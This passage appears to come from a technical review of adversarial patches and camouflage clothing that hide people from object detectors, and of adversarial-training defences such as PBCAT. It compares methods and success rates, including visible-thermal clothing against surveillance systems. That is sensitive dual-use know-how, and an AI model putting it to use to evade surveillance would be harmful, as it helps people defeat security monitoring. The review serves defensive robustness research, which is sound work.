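AdvTexture, from Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), is a pattern whose opposite edges match, so it can repeat across a roll of cloth without visible joins. During optimisation, the attacker cuts windows from random positions in the repeating pattern and pastes them onto people like ordinary patches. Any sufficiently large piece of the cloth should then work, wherever it is cut from, and some of the pattern faces the camera from every side. The optimisation still uses flat patches and ignores how cloth curves around a body.

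In AdvCaT (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker puts the texture on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person, renders the model from many angles against photographed backgrounds, and distorts the texture to imitate creases. The pattern must also look like camouflage. It consists of coloured regions around control points, and the optimiser changes the regions by moving the points.

Covering the body is not enough to hide a person. When Zhang and colleagues used AdvCaT's rendering method without the camouflage requirement, an undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.52 with a random texture and 0.03 with an optimised one.

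The advantage at different viewing angles is harder to establish, because detectors miss some people from the side whatever they wear. Wang and colleagues measured attack success at six horizontal angles in simulation. AdvCaT's success rate ranged from 19.6% at 45 degrees to 77.0% at 90 degrees, but random camouflage also reached 49.3% at 90 degrees. AdvPatch did worse than random camouflage at all six angles. But in the physical tests of Zhang and colleagues, most defended detectors performed best on side views, probably because less of the fabric was visible.

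Wang and colleagues' own design, AdvTiles, divides the outfit into a grid and fills each cell with one of 76 small camouflage tiles. The optimiser adjusts the shapes on each tile and chooses which tile goes where, with penalties for edges that don't match. AdvTiles can change one small area without disturbing the rest, whereas AdvCaT's control points affect whole regions. In simulation, AdvTiles succeeded in at least 95% of cases at every horizontal angle. Its overall success rate against YOLOv5 was 97.5%, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT.

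Tiled AdvReal and tiled AdvTexture did almost as well, at 97.2% and 96.9%, and the differences are within the reported variation. The main contribution of AdvTiles is that a very strong attack can now look like ordinary camouflage. The comparison used undefended detectors, so it gives no direct evidence of how well training on patches would work.

*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) goes further and matches clothing to its surroundings, for people seen from drones. A diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step, produces the texture. One penalty pulls the texture's colours towards military camouflage, and another keeps its local contrast at a chosen level. These penalties raised its colour similarity to the background from 64.22% to 75.32%. The texture hid people from an undefended Faster R-CNN in about 93% of cases.

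The success rates quoted here depend on how closely a box must match the person to count as a detection, which Yan and colleagues also varied. AdvTexture succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 62.20% of cases with the usual overlap of 0.5, but in only 8.12% when any "person" box with an overlap above 0.01 counted as a detection. In most of its apparent successes, therefore, the detector still drew a "person" box, but of the wrong size or in the wrong place, and such a box would still alert a guard. VFACamou succeeded in 93% of cases under both rules. Zhang and colleagues used the 0.5 rule, so some of their successes may also be misplaced boxes.

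The rival attacks in this comparison may have been weaker than they could have been. The version of AdvPatch made on Faster R-CNN hid people from YOLOv8 more often (47.78%) than the version made on YOLOv8 itself (28.38%), though one would expect the reverse. VFACamou's lead over the rival attacks is probably less certain than the gap in success rates suggests.

### False objects instead of missed ones

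All these attacks are meant to lower the scores of boxes around real people. An attacker may instead want a confident box where there is no object. DPATCH, an early example by Liu and colleagues, was a patch designed to be the only object the detector reported.

Hiding attacks can also create false objects as a side effect. Wang and colleagues note that tiled AdvReal causes many false "person" detections. The untiled version seems to cause even more. If each of the 1,216 test images contains one person, the untiled version's precision and recall imply roughly 1,000 false boxes, compared with about 20 for untiled AdvPatch. A test that counts only missed people would not count these false detections.

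Retraining on images of people carrying patches gives a detector little training against attacks that make it detect people who aren't there. It learns to detect a person despite a patch, but the images needn't include a patch on a wall or an empty road. The detector might even learn to treat the patch as a sign that a person is present. This is speculation, and Tan and colleagues and Bayer and colleagues tested it poorly in their retraining experiments because they measured only AP on people carrying patches.

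### A different sensor

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so a pattern in printed ink hardly shows up. Attackers have to use materials that change the thermal image. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, 2024) presents stickers designed to hide a real car from infrared detectors that view it from any side or from above. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes clothes with a hidden pattern that a built-in heater activates within 50 seconds. The pattern works on both visible and infrared cameras, with reported success rates above 80% in physical tests.

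Some detectors combine visible and thermal images, partly in the hope that fooling both at once is harder. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (May 2026), Zhu, Zeng and colleagues tested this with clothing in which each small area carries either printed colour, which affects the visible image, or aluminium film, which mainly affects the thermal one. Because no spot can have both, the optimiser must choose the colours and the film's layout together.

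The adversarial clothes were tested against three detectors that merge visible and thermal data at different stages, and a pair of YOLOv11 detectors that handle the two images separately. In simulation, the clothes succeeded in 98.8% to 100% of cases. In physical tests with five volunteers and 5,220 pairs of images, success rates ranged from 61.2% to 79.2% and averaged 71.0%. People in ordinary clothes escaped detection in 9.4% to 19.6% of cases.

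The source model mattered here too. Clothes designed using any one of the merging detectors hid people from the YOLOv11 pair in at most 1% of simulated cases, compared with 96.2% for clothes designed using all four systems together.

Zhu and colleagues then tried eight defences, one of which was adversarial training. Four others alter the image before detection: total variance minimisation smooths it, bit squeezing reduces the number of colour levels, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and pixel masking removes some of the pixels. The other three (PAD, NAPGuard and Jedi) are designed to locate the patch. The attack success rate was still at least 70% with these defences.

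The main text gives only that one lower bound for all eight defences, with no separate figure for adversarial training. The set-up is in a supplement, and the main text doesn't specify whether the test was digital or physical, which makes a large difference to what 70% means. In simulation, where the clothes succeeded almost every time, a defence could have prevented up to 30% of the successes and still fit the description. In the physical test, where the average was 71.0% without a defence, the same bound would mean that the defences achieved almost nothing.

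It is also unclear which attacks the adversarially trained detector was trained on. For this defence, Zhu and colleagues cite *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy about small changes to whole images. If they followed that method, the detector was not trained on patches. In that case, the test shows that visible-thermal clothing can defeat one kind of adversarially trained detector, but not how well training on square patches would protect a detector against such clothing.

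### Which parts of the order have evidence

To establish the order, someone would have to train one detector on square patches and then introduce the seven kinds of change one at a time, which none of these experiments does. The evidence is strongest at the near end of the scale, where resistance carried over to hundreds of patches from the same source model but hardly at all to NaPatch. However, that comparison combines two experiments on different detectors.

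A new source model has no fixed rank, because its effect ranges from almost none to severe. Results for changes in size, number and coverage are hard to interpret for a different reason. Larger patterns also hide people better from undefended detectors, so a low score against them may reflect a stronger attack rather than a failure of the training to carry over.

Tan and colleagues retrained three YOLOv3 models, and two of them almost completely resisted TCEGA, which comes from the method behind AdvTexture but was pasted on as an ordinary patch. The pattern alone was apparently not very far from the training patches, so if adversarial clothing is far from them, its coverage is the more likely reason.

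Ranking whole-body textures as farther from the training attacks than naturalistic patches is a guess, since no experiment compares the two on a detector trained on square patches. Ranking false-object and thermal attacks as the farthest is also a guess, but a reasonable one, because training on patched people provides no examples of false objects and training on visible images provides no thermal data.

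Real attacks usually differ from the training attacks in several ways at once. Visible-thermal clothing, for example, differs from a square patch in its method, source model, coverage and sensor. Even if its exact success rate against a patch-trained detector were known, it would be unclear which of these differences made the training fail.

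## Why training against some attacks does not protect against others

The literature contains five main explanations for why an adversarially trained detector still misses people who carry a pattern it was not trained on. Several can apply to the same detector. The evidence ranges from proofs to guesses, and nearly all of the theory concerns image classifiers, not detectors.

### Training covers only the attacks it samples

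By definition, the min-max formula optimizes resistance only to perturbations in its set $S$. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) notes that other researchers have called the result overfitting to the training perturbation. Resistance may still carry over to other perturbations, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

In the most direct experiment on detectors, Li and colleagues used min-max training on square patches to train Faster R-CNN, then tested it with adaptive attacks from three families. The table compares its AP50 with that of an ordinary detector and that of a detector min-max trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations.

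| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Min-max, patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Min-max, ℓ∞ perturbations only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |

Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against the two textures. Surprisingly, it didn't help against AdvPatch either, although AdvPatch is also a square patch. One difference is that AdvPatch is stronger. It can use any colour, whereas Li and colleagues by default let each pixel in a training patch change by at most 64 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, so AdvPatch was outside $S$ too. But they give no score for this detector on its own training patches. The training may have failed even inside $S$, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about whether protection carries over to other attacks.

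The limits of $S$ do not fully explain the last row. The ℓ∞-trained detector was not trained on patches or textures, yet it did much better than the patch-trained detector against all three attacks. The objective explains why there is no guarantee against unseen attacks, but we can't use it to predict which ones will succeed.

Adversarial patches and textures have common features that a detector could learn. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a wavelet transform to measure how strong an image's details are at different scales. They compared five AdvPatches and five AdvTextures, all made to attack Faster R-CNN, with 16 ordinary image patches. Both kinds of attack had much stronger details at the five finest of six scales. The sample is small, and an attacker who knows about the difference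 might be able to avoid it. Still, training on patches could in principle have taught the detector something useful about textures.

### What a mathematical bound can predict

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when resistance to a known set of attacks carries over to a larger, unknown one. They call the training set of attacks the source, $S$, and the larger set the target, $T$. They split the network into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final part $g$, which turns those numbers into class scores. Their central quantity is the variation of the features,

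$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

where $T(x)$ contains every version of the image $x$ that the attacker can produce. Variation is therefore the largest distance between the features of any two such versions, averaged over images.

Write $L_S$ and $L_T$ for the network's average loss under the worst attack in each set. The bound is

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

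Because $T$ contains $S$, the worst image in $S(x)$ and the worst image in $T(x)$ are both in $T(x)$, so the distance between their features is at most the maximum in the definition of variation. The final part of the network multiplies that distance by at most $\sigma$, and the loss multiplies it by at most a further $\rho$. Averaging over images gives the bound.

The bound assumes that the target contains the source and that the factors $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are finite, which means the loss and $g$ must be Lipschitz. A defender who doesn't know $T$ can't compute $V(h,T)$, so Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduce an expansion function $s$. It satisfies $s(V(h,S))\ge V(h,T)$ for every feature extractor $h$ that the training could produce, and it shrinks to zero as its input does. If such a function exists, the defender can tighten the bound by reducing variation over the known attacks.

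They prove that one exists for linear feature extractors and ℓp perturbations (a family of whole-image changes that includes ℓ∞) if the extractor's strongest and weakest responses to changes of equal size differ by a limited factor. They also show that none exists when $S$ contains only the unaltered image, because every extractor then has zero variation over $S$, however much it varies over $T$.

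Square patches can cause much the same failure. If the training patches always cover the chest, a feature extractor that uses only the legs has zero variation over those patches, but a pattern on the trousers can change its features a great deal. No expansion function exists unless something makes the network use the chest. Random patch positions weaken this argument because they leave no part of the body always uncovered.

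Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal added a penalty on source variation to min-max training. Without the penalty, a network trained on ℓ2 perturbations, which are changes to an image limited in overall size, correctly classified 66.65% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy fell to 0.76% when the attacker could also bend the image slightly. With the penalty, accuracy against this stronger attack was 34.40%, though accuracy on clean images was about three points lower. Stable features can therefore help a great deal against an attack that the training never used.

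The assumption that the target contains the source doesn't hold for a square patch and a texture, unless the target is defined as the two together. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and bounds the difference in loss between any two attacks. The bound adds up how far each attack can move the network's outputs from their values on the clean image, plus a term for sampling error.

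Both papers tested only image classifiers. The mathematics might extend to a detector's training loss if the assignment of boxes to objects stays fixed. It doesn't extend directly to missed people or AP, because a tiny change in a box's score can push it below the threshold and remove it. Strong patches would also make the variation large, and the bound may then be too loose to be informative. A large bound doesn't show that an attack will succeed, and Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal warn that their bounds may predict the loss from unforeseen attacks poorly. For detectors, the theory is a reason to want stable features, but it can't be used to identify which patches are dangerous.

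### Fixed patches can be learned as patterns

In fixed-patch retraining, the detector can lower its loss by learning to recognise the patches and discount them. The best evidence comes from comparing old patches with new ones made by the same method. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) made 50 patches against a version of YOLOv5, then retrained it on an equal mix of patched and clean images. To vary the patches, they optimised each one on a new small, random batch of photographs. After retraining, they ran the same attack again on the new weights.

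| Share of objects missed (%) | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of random noise | 52.5 | 17.8 |
| The patches used in training | 62.1 | 16.2 |
| New patches made against the retrained detector | – | 58.8 |

Retraining the detector cut the success of the old patches by 46 points, but new patches optimised against the retrained detector were only about three points less successful than the old ones had originally been. Lee and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement in the model's inherent robustness, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of about three points.

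Retraining also made the detector much better at handling squares of random noise, which weren't adversarial (see the row for random noise), so it had evidently learned something about square obstructions in general rather than simply memorising 50 patches. But the adversarial pattern caused about 10 points more misses than noise before retraining, and the new patches caused 41 points more afterwards. Most of what the detector had learned concerned obstruction, and the optimiser could still find patterns that exploited its new weights.

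More varied training patches might help, and Bayer and colleagues attribute the forgetting they saw in YOLOv10 to a lack of diversity. But the YOLOv5 result suggests that variety within one method isn't enough, since those 50 patches were meant to be diverse. It is well established that new patches fool retrained detectors. It is less certain what the network learns about the old patches, because neither experiment examined its internal features.

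### A patch can become a cue to where the object is

Many training pipelines put the patch at the centre of the person's box and scale it to the box, so the detector can use the patch to infer the box. If the patch's edge is always one fifth of the box's diagonal, a patch 40 pixels wide means a diagonal of 200 pixels, and only the box's proportions remain unknown. A detector that relies on this shortcut will do well on patched training images without learning to recognise a partly covered person. The shortcut doesn't work against an attack that has no such patch, such as a texture over the whole outfit.

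Li and colleagues call this information leakage and place each patch at a random position within the box. Their patch size is still a fixed fraction of the box's diagonal, so it reveals the size of the box. Bayer and colleagues vary both position and size when they train YOLOv10, but they place every training patch inside a person's box, so a patch always indicates a person. They warn that if too many people in the training images carry patches, the detector may treat the patch as part of a person and report people who aren't there, so they give each person a 25% chance of carrying one. Neither group compared detectors trained with and without the cue.

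The YOLOv5 results contain a possible sign of the shortcut, which Lee and colleagues don't discuss. The retrained detector had an mAP of 46.8 on clean images, averaged over several overlap requirements. On images with its training patches, mAP was 75.5, and with squares of random noise it was about 75. Covering part of an object should make it harder to find. If the clean and patched tests used comparable images, the detector was most likely using the squares to locate objects. Otherwise, the higher scores may just reflect easier images.

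Counting false detections around patches placed away from people would test for this shortcut. Bayer and colleagues add patches at random places when they evaluate YOLOv10, but they report only AP. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found that most defences and evaluations there also implicitly assume a fixed patch position. The shortcut is plausible and easy to test for, but there is little direct evidence for it so far.

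### Resistance to one attack can shift reliance to features that another exploits

Training against one attack can make a detector more vulnerable to another. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a detector computes a person's score as a weighted sum of two features, such as the outline of the head and the shape of the legs. Each feature has value 1 and weight 1, so the score without an attack is 2. The detector reports a person if the score is at least 1.

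Attack A lowers the first feature by 1.5, and attack B lowers the second by 0.8. Retraining against A changes the weights on the two features to 0.2 and 1.8, respectively.

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (0.2, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Attack A | 1 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1 = 0.5, missed | 0.2 × (−0.5) + 1.8 × 1 = 1.7, found |
| Attack B | 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2, found | 0.2 × 1 + 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.56, missed |

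The retrained detector performs as well on clean images as the original and resists the attack it was trained on, but attack B, which failed against the original, now succeeds.

No pair of weights that adds up to 2 can withstand both attacks. Resisting A requires a second weight of at least 1.33, and resisting B requires one of at most 1.25. (Larger weights would solve the problem, but they would also raise the scores of things that aren't people.) If B took only 0.7, weights of 0.6 and 1.4 would withstand both attacks, but training on A alone would not favor them over 0.2 and 1.8, which withstand A but not B. So a new weakness may be an unavoidable trade-off, or it may just result from which solution the training found.

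Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that a trade-off between robustness to different types of attack is unavoidable in a simple classification task. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are mostly noise but correlate slightly with it. Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 for a positive example and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

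An ℓ∞ attack that shifts every feature by 0.04 moves the average sum of the weak features from 200 to −200 but hardly affects the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack limits the total change over all features. With a limit of 2, it can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack and fails against the ℓ1 attack, while one that relies on the sum does the opposite. For attacks of these sizes, Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier can have an average error below one half across the two, so none can do better than always giving the same answer. They prove a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ perturbations and small rotations and shifts.

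The trade-off between attacks is less extreme on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations classified 71.0% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could use whichever of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 worked better on each image. A network trained only on ℓ1 perturbations kept 53.1% in the same test, so robustness carried over much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. Training on the more damaging of the two attacks for each image raised accuracy to 61.1%, compared with the 66.2% that one network could have reached without any trade-off.

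In this case, most of the fragility came from leaving ℓ1 perturbations out of training, which led to a loss of almost 45 points. The trade-off between the two kinds of robustness led to a loss of about five.

Attackers can also combine perturbations. A network trained on both ℓ∞ perturbations and rotations with shifts kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could use only one type per image, but 56.0% when the attacker could blend weaker versions of both. Tramèr and Boneh found a smaller drop for blends of ℓ∞ and ℓ1, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Physical attacks that change pattern, coverage and position together might benefit similarly, though these experiments didn't include any.

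Later work has mostly looked for ways to train on several perturbation types more effectively or with less computation. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* proposes picking one type at random at each step, conjecturing that training has to cover all the types but doesn't have to use them all at once. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) describes two other approaches, one that merges the different attacks into a single procedure and one that briefly fine-tunes a network to save computation.

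The trade-off remains despite these efforts. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) analyses it in certified defences, whose robustness is proved rather than tested with attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues found that fine-tuning a classifier on a new attack weakens its resistance to earlier ones, much as YOLOv10 lost resistance to old patches.

Some results on detectors fit this explanation, but none establish it. YOLOv3's drop on UpcPatch after retraining is one. Another comes from Li and colleagues' tests of FCOS, a one-stage detector. Min-max training on ℓ∞ perturbations raised its AP50 on AdvTexture from 0.0 to 30.1 and on AdvCaT from 0.1 to 17.7, but lowered it on AdvPatch from 53.9 to 29.9. The same kind of training made Faster R-CNN more resistant to all three, so the effect depends on the detector. The FCOS comparison is also imperfect because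 the undefended model came ready-made from a public repository and may have differed in other aspects of its training.

A detector can evidently also lose most of its resistance to one texture while keeping its resistance to another. Li and colleagues' full method divides each training patch into small squares and keeps the half to which the loss is most sensitive. When they used single pixels instead of 64 squares per patch, AP50 fell from 60.2 to 20.4 on AdvTexture but rose from 56.4 to 59.4 on AdvCaT. They report both 60.2 and 63.3 for what appears to be the same model on AdvTexture, so the 3-point rise is too small to count, but the 40-point fall is far larger than that discrepancy. Nobody has traced any of these changes to particular features inside the detector, as the two-feature explanation would require.

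### A wider range of attacks can make training fail

Li and colleagues tried to widen the range of attacks used in training by enlarging the training patches, this time with 16 squares per patch and faint ℓ∞ perturbations over the whole image. The table shows the AP50 of three versions of Faster R-CNN.

| Edge of the training patch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for this test | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
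| 1.5 times as long | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| Twice as long | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

Doubling the patches' edge length halved the score on AdvTexture, even though larger patches are closer in size to a texture that covers the whole outfit. The score on AdvPatch fell by 15 points. But the score on AdvCaT was lowest at the middle size and nearly as high at the largest size as at the smallest.

A related test varied how much of each patch the training used. The score on AdvTexture was 43.7 when training kept 30% of the squares, 60.2 when it kept half, and 19.0 when it kept 70%. The score rose and then fell as coverage increased, and the method is very sensitive to the amount. These appear to be single runs, so some of the variation may be chance.

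Li and colleagues report slow convergence and poor robustness with large patches. They guess that the network has too little capacity, or that a large patch destroys the information about the object. The second guess looks doubtful for this experiment, because a person should still be recognisable under the patch. On a box twice as tall as it is wide, doubling the patch's edge increases its share of the box's area from 20% to 80%, but the method then discards half of the squares, and the default limit prevents any remaining pixel from changing by more than about a quarter of the brightness range. If slow convergence is the main problem, longer training might solve it, but they didn't test this.

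Training on more attacks can also appear to work when it hasn't. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network to recognise handwritten digits under gradient-based ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The network learned internal thresholds that left the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks with no gradient to follow, so these attacks found few inputs that fooled it, and the training loss fell. Its accuracy was only 52% against attacks that don't need gradients. This effect is called gradient masking. It probably doesn't explain the trouble with large patches, because it would have kept the detector's scores high under the gradient-based attacks that Li and colleagues used.

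A network may also resist every attack on its training images and still do poorly when the same attacks are applied to new images. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on two perturbation types. The networks reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images but about 61% to 66% on attacked test images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised examples because they couldn't learn features that withstood both attacks. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) instead treats the difficulty as an optimisation problem and adjusts how much each perturbation type counts during training.

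A detector that has memorised its training images needs more data, while one that can't fit them needs a larger network, longer training or a better optimiser. The loss on attacked training images would help show which problem a detector has, but Li and colleagues don't report it for the detectors trained on larger patches.

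## Training methods meant to carry over to unseen attacks

Larger training patches made Faster R-CNN less robust, so Li and colleagues looked for another way to attack the whole image during training. In October 2025, at the computer vision conference ICCV, they presented patch-based composite adversarial training (PBCAT), which adds small patches and very faint noise to the same training image. Under adaptive attack, a Faster R-CNN trained this way kept an AP50 of 60.2 on AdvTexture and 56.4 on AdvCaT, two kinds of adversarial clothing it had not been trained on. The undefended detector scored below 1 on both. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that all adversarially trained detectors are fragile to unseen attacks.

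### Why faint noise helps against clothing

PBCAT takes its noise from ℓ∞ training. ℓ∞ training alone gave Faster R-CNN considerable protection against both kinds of clothing, even though an ℓ∞ perturbation can't be worn, because it covers the background as well as the person. The detector in that test used AdvOD, a recipe that two members of the PBCAT team had published earlier without testing it on patches or clothing.

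A rough calculation suggests why it helps. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the detector's loss rises with the value of pixel $i$. A small change $\delta$ to the image then raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can raise it by about

$$\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$$

and an attacker who may change only the pixels in a patch $P$, by up to $\beta$, can raise it by about

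$$\beta\sum_{i\in P}|g_i|$$

The detector's sensitivity summed over the pixels in a patch is part of the sum over the whole image, so training that makes the detector less sensitive to faint noise everywhere also limits the harm a patch can do. If the detector were equally sensitive to every pixel, a patch that could change each pixel by up to 64 brightness steps would need to cover one sixteenth of the image to do as much harm as noise of up to 4 steps over all of it.

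The approximation holds only for small changes. A printed pattern can shift a pixel by 200 steps, and the rates $g_i$ change along the way, so the argument suggests some benefit but doesn't guarantee it. Earlier results on classifiers were similarly mixed. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) tested ℓ∞ training against patterned eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and stickers that fool stop-sign classifiers. The training was quite ineffective in some settings and somewhat better in others. Training on an attack that more closely resembled physical objects protected significantly better.

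Some of the benefit on detectors seems to depend on adversarially training the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, before detector training starts. AdvOD starts from a backbone already adversarially trained as an image classifier. Li and colleagues also tested MTD, an older ℓ∞ method, without such a backbone. MTD came close to AdvOD on AdvPatch (54.6 against 56.1) and AdvCaT (34.5 against 39.6), but scored only 1.4 on AdvTexture, where AdvOD scored 30.5.

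The backbone alone isn't enough to resist AdvTexture. Faster R-CNN trained only on square patches, apparently with the same backbone, scored 1.6 on it. Resistance seems to need both the backbone and the faint noise, though AdvOD and MTD may differ in other ways that matter.

### How PBCAT makes a training image

PBCAT repeats these steps:

1. Give each object in the photograph a 50% chance of carrying a patch. Choose the patch's position at random, favouring the centre of the object's box, and set its edge to 28% of the box's diagonal.
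2. Run the altered photograph through the detector. One backward pass gives the rate at which the loss changes with every weight and every pixel.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss.
4. Update the perturbations to raise it. Pixels in the patch move 8 steps at a time, up to a total of 64. The faint noise can move any pixel in the image by up to 4.
5. Divide the patch into an 8 × 8 grid. Average the size of the pixel gradients in each of the 64 squares, and keep the 32 squares with the highest averages.
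6. Add those squares and the faint noise to the photograph, then return to step 2.

In symbols, the total change to a photograph $x$ is

$$\delta=\mathrm{Apply}(\delta_p\odot M,\,x)+\delta_g$$

where $\delta_p$ is the patch perturbation, the mask $M$ is one in the squares kept and zero elsewhere, Apply pastes the result onto the photograph, and $\delta_g$ is the faint noise. Training then solves, approximately,

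$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_p\|_\infty\le\beta,\;\|\delta_g\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

with $\beta=64/255$ and $\epsilon=4/255$. The mask isn't part of the maximisation. Step 5 picks the squares by a rule of thumb, on the assumption that areas with large gradients are the ones where an attack does most harm.

PBCAT uses FreeAT to avoid the extra passes that usually make min-max training slow. FreeAT computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbations in the same backward pass. PBCAT trains on each batch of photographs eight times in a row so that the perturbations can grow, and makes fewer passes through the whole dataset to compensate. The attack is cruder than a full search because each weight update uses a perturbation computed for slightly older weights.

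### Which ingredient makes the protection carry over

Li and colleagues trained several reduced versions of PBCAT. The table compares the AP50 under adaptive attack of three versions of Faster R-CNN with that of AdvOD, whose recipe the researchers largely followed.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Noise and a whole square patch | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
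| Noise and a random half of the patch's squares | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Noise and the most sensitive half (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Adding a whole square patch to the noise improved the score on AdvPatch by nearly 17 points but halved the score on AdvCaT, a drop that testing only on patches would have missed. Keeping a random half of the squares raised the score on AdvCaT but gave an even lower score on AdvTexture. Only the version that kept the most sensitive squares scored higher than the noise alone on all three attacks.

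The gain on AdvTexture depends almost entirely on how PBCAT chooses squares. Choosing them at random lowers the score by 46 points on AdvTexture but by only 9 on AdvPatch. Li and colleagues explain why sensitive areas make good training targets, but not why choosing them matters so much more for AdvTexture, and nobody could have deduced the difference from the description of the method.

This sensitivity also makes it less certain that the textures count as unseen. Li and colleagues compared different numbers of squares, patch sizes and shares of squares kept, and they report scores for each comparison on the same three attacks as the main test. If they used those scores to choose the final settings, they tuned PBCAT on AdvTexture and AdvCaT, even though they didn't train on them. Testing on a texture that played no part in these choices would give a fairer estimate of how well PBCAT resists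 unseen attacks.

### The same method on other detectors

PBCAT doesn't assume any particular detector design. Li and colleagues also applied it to FCOS and DN-DETR, with slightly different patch settings.

| Detector and training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, undefended | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, ℓ∞ training | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
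| DN-DETR, undefended | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, ℓ∞ training | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT did better than ℓ∞ training in every column, so its advantage isn't limited to Faster R-CNN. But even with PBCAT, FCOS remains vulnerable to AdvCaT and DN-DETR to AdvTexture, while Faster R-CNN resists both about equally well. ℓ∞ training gave Faster R-CNN substantial protection against both textures but gave DN-DETR none. It made FCOS more vulnerable to AdvPatch, and PBCAT scored only four points higher than no defence against that attack.

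*LipSSD* (2026), which studies a different way of making detectors robust, warns that adversarial training depends on a specific attack objective, budget and detection loss, and so may not transfer to other attacks or architectures. The PBCAT results support this for architectures, so a defender who plans to deploy DN-DETR can't rely on the Faster R-CNN scores.

PGDPatch is a small square patch that the attacker computes separately for each photograph. It is the closest of the test attacks to PBCAT's training patches, yet PBCAT's advantage over ℓ∞ training was only about one point on FCOS and DN-DETR and seven on Faster R-CNN, far less than on AdvPatch. So PBCAT's benefit isn't mainly resistance to the patches in its own training images.

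Li and colleagues left YOLO detectors out of their PBCAT experiments, although most of the retraining experiments use them. They argue that a detector needs an adversarially trained backbone for adversarial training to succeed, and nobody had released one for YOLO's custom networks. They expect PBCAT to work on YOLO too, but this is untested.

### How new the test attacks were

The three main attacks on PBCAT differed from its training patches in colour range and method of generation. The two textures also differed in coverage. The attacker optimised all three against the trained detector, which makes this a much harder test of resistance to new attacks than the replayed patches in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

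The test is still narrow. Xiaolin Hu co-authored PBCAT and both clothing attacks, which probably helped the team run the attacks properly but means that the textures represent one research group's approach. PBCAT-trained detectors also have not been tested against two newer, stronger attacks, VFACamou and a clothing attack called UV-Attack. In tests by Yan and colleagues, who developed VFACamou, AdvTexture hid people from an undefended Faster R-CNN in 12.08% of cases, compared with 43.28% for UV-Attack and 93.02% for VFACamou. The size of the gap is doubtful because AdvTexture did far more damage in the tests by Li and colleagues.

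PBCAT did very well against patches made on other models. The naturalistic patch NatPatch lowered the undefended Faster R-CNN's AP50 to 54.4, and the transfer patch T-SEA lowered it to 31.7. The PBCAT version scored 86.3 and 90.9 on the same patches. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, retraining barely helped against naturalistic patches. But the attacker made NatPatch and T-SEA on the undefended detector, so the scores don't show how PBCAT would handle a naturalistic patch optimised against it.

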